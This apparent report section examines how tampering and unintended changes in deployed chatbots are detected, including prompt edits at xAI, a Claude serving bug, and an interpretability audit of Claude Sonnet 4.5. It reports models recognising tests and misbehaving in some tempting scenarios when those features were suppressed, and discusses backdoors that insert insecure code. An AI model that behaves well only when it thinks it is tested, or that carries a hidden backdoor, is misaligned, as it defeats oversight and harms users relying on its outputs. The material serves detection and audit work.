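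Checking the outputs could have caught the fault. Engineers could send test prompts at a temperature of zero, a setting at which the model should always choose the most probable token, and then run the answers through a trusted copy of the model. Every token should be the one the copy ranks most probable, except where rounding reverses a near-tie. Any other mismatch would show a fault somewhere in the service.

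Anthropic found the bugs because users kept complaining. Its own evaluations had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day the company made a routine change to how it distributed traffic, but staff didn't immediately connect the two. They eventually reproduced the compiler bug in a small program that gave correct results on ordinary processors. They couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4, so it is uncertain whether the bug affected that model, but they reversed the change there too.

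### What settled each case

The table sets out what the companies' accounts imply about the weights and how the cause came to light.

| Incident | Was the change authorised? | Weights before and after | How the cause came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February | No, an employee acted alone | Same | Users read the prompt |
| Grok, May | No | Same | Internal investigation, no details given |
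| Grok, July 4 weekend | Yes | Not stated | xAI published the prompt |
| Grok, July 7–8 | The update presumably, the old instructions no | Same | Engineers removed lines and watched the effect |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Different | OpenAI reviewed its changes to training |
| Claude | The updates yes, the bugs no | Same for the compiler bug | User reports, then reproducing the faults |

None of these accounts mentions anyone looking at activations or features. That is expected for authorisation, which depends on a company's rules. xAI could call the May change unauthorised because someone had bypassed its review process. The same edit would have broken no rule at a company where anyone may edit the prompt. It is less clear whether the February change was unauthorised, because Babuschkin complained that the employee hadn't asked anyone but didn't mention a rule requiring them to ask.

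The record is also biased towards changes that are easy to see. These incidents became public because thousands of people saw strange answers. A backdoor that inserts insecure code for one company's programmers would not draw that kind of attention, and it is the kind of change for which an examiner most needs to look inside the model. The incidents therefore don't show that interpretability is useless against tampering, but they suggest that when a deployed chatbot suddenly behaves oddly, an investigator should check the prompt, the serving software and the change log before examining the model's internal features.

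### Internal comparisons before a release

The comparison that found the sycophancy-related features was part of a larger audit described in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They checked that the SAE also worked on other saved versions. They then ran an early version and the final one on the same sets of prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.

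Several of the ten features whose activation rose most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct concerned fake or fictional content. The model also wrote more often that it thought it was being tested. To find out whether this affected its behavior, the researchers suppressed such features while running the model on 100 of these scenarios. The model never misbehaved without suppression. Suppressing the most influential features raised the misbehavior rate to 8 or 9%, while suppressing ten random features left it at zero. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios.

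The comparison therefore found a change that Anthropic hadn't intended and that could make the model look safer in tests than in use. An examiner might mistake this change for tampering, because a malicious developer might train a model to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Anthropic's more innocent explanation is that the training had included scenarios very similar to the tests, and that recognising a test may simply make the model pay more attention to its ethical principles. None of the features that changed the most were related to deception or secrecy, though Anthropic concedes that this doesn't rule deception out. An examiner who saw the features but didn't know what the training contained would have found the innocent explanation harder to support.

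The researchers also compared the final version with Claude Sonnet 4, using logits instead of activations. They exaggerated the difference between the models with

amplified logit = new + α × (new − old)

If a token has a logit of 3 in the new model and 2 in the old one, setting α to 1 gives it an amplified logit of 4. The researchers then generated text from the amplified logits, which makes rare new behaviours easier to notice. The amplified model recognised tests earlier and more often. Its responses were also blunter and sometimes included a "reality check" for users who had their facts wrong. Anthropic attributes this bluntness to its efforts to reduce sycophancy.

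Anthropic tried activation oracles and SAE features as practical tools on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. For Claude Mythos Preview, *White-Box Interpretability* lists features with names such as "rootkit/backdoor" and "avoiding suspicion", which help researchers follow what the model is doing during a task. An active "backdoor" feature may just mean that the model is reading about backdoors, so it isn't evidence that someone planted one.

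It's less clear how much such findings affect release decisions. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but gave the model's increased capabilities as the reason. It released Sonnet 4.5 and concluded from the internal analysis that both its behavioural tests and its interpretability methods needed improvement. Workload is another obstacle, since Anthropic warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of features, and a reviewer would need some way to choose among them before a release date.

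### Tampered weights in circulation

None of the companies blamed an intruder for altering a weight file, and researchers made the backdoored language models in the experiments to test their methods. The detectors therefore remain untested on models that an attacker is known to have modified and put into circulation.

We can infer little from this about how common tampered files are. Liu and Tsai found that outsiders lack the information to rebuild popular quantised downloads exactly. A tampered copy could therefore circulate for a long time before anyone recognised it.

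To confirm a case, an examiner would need a failed hash check and a test showing that the change does harm. Attributing the change to an intruder would also require upload records or an admission.
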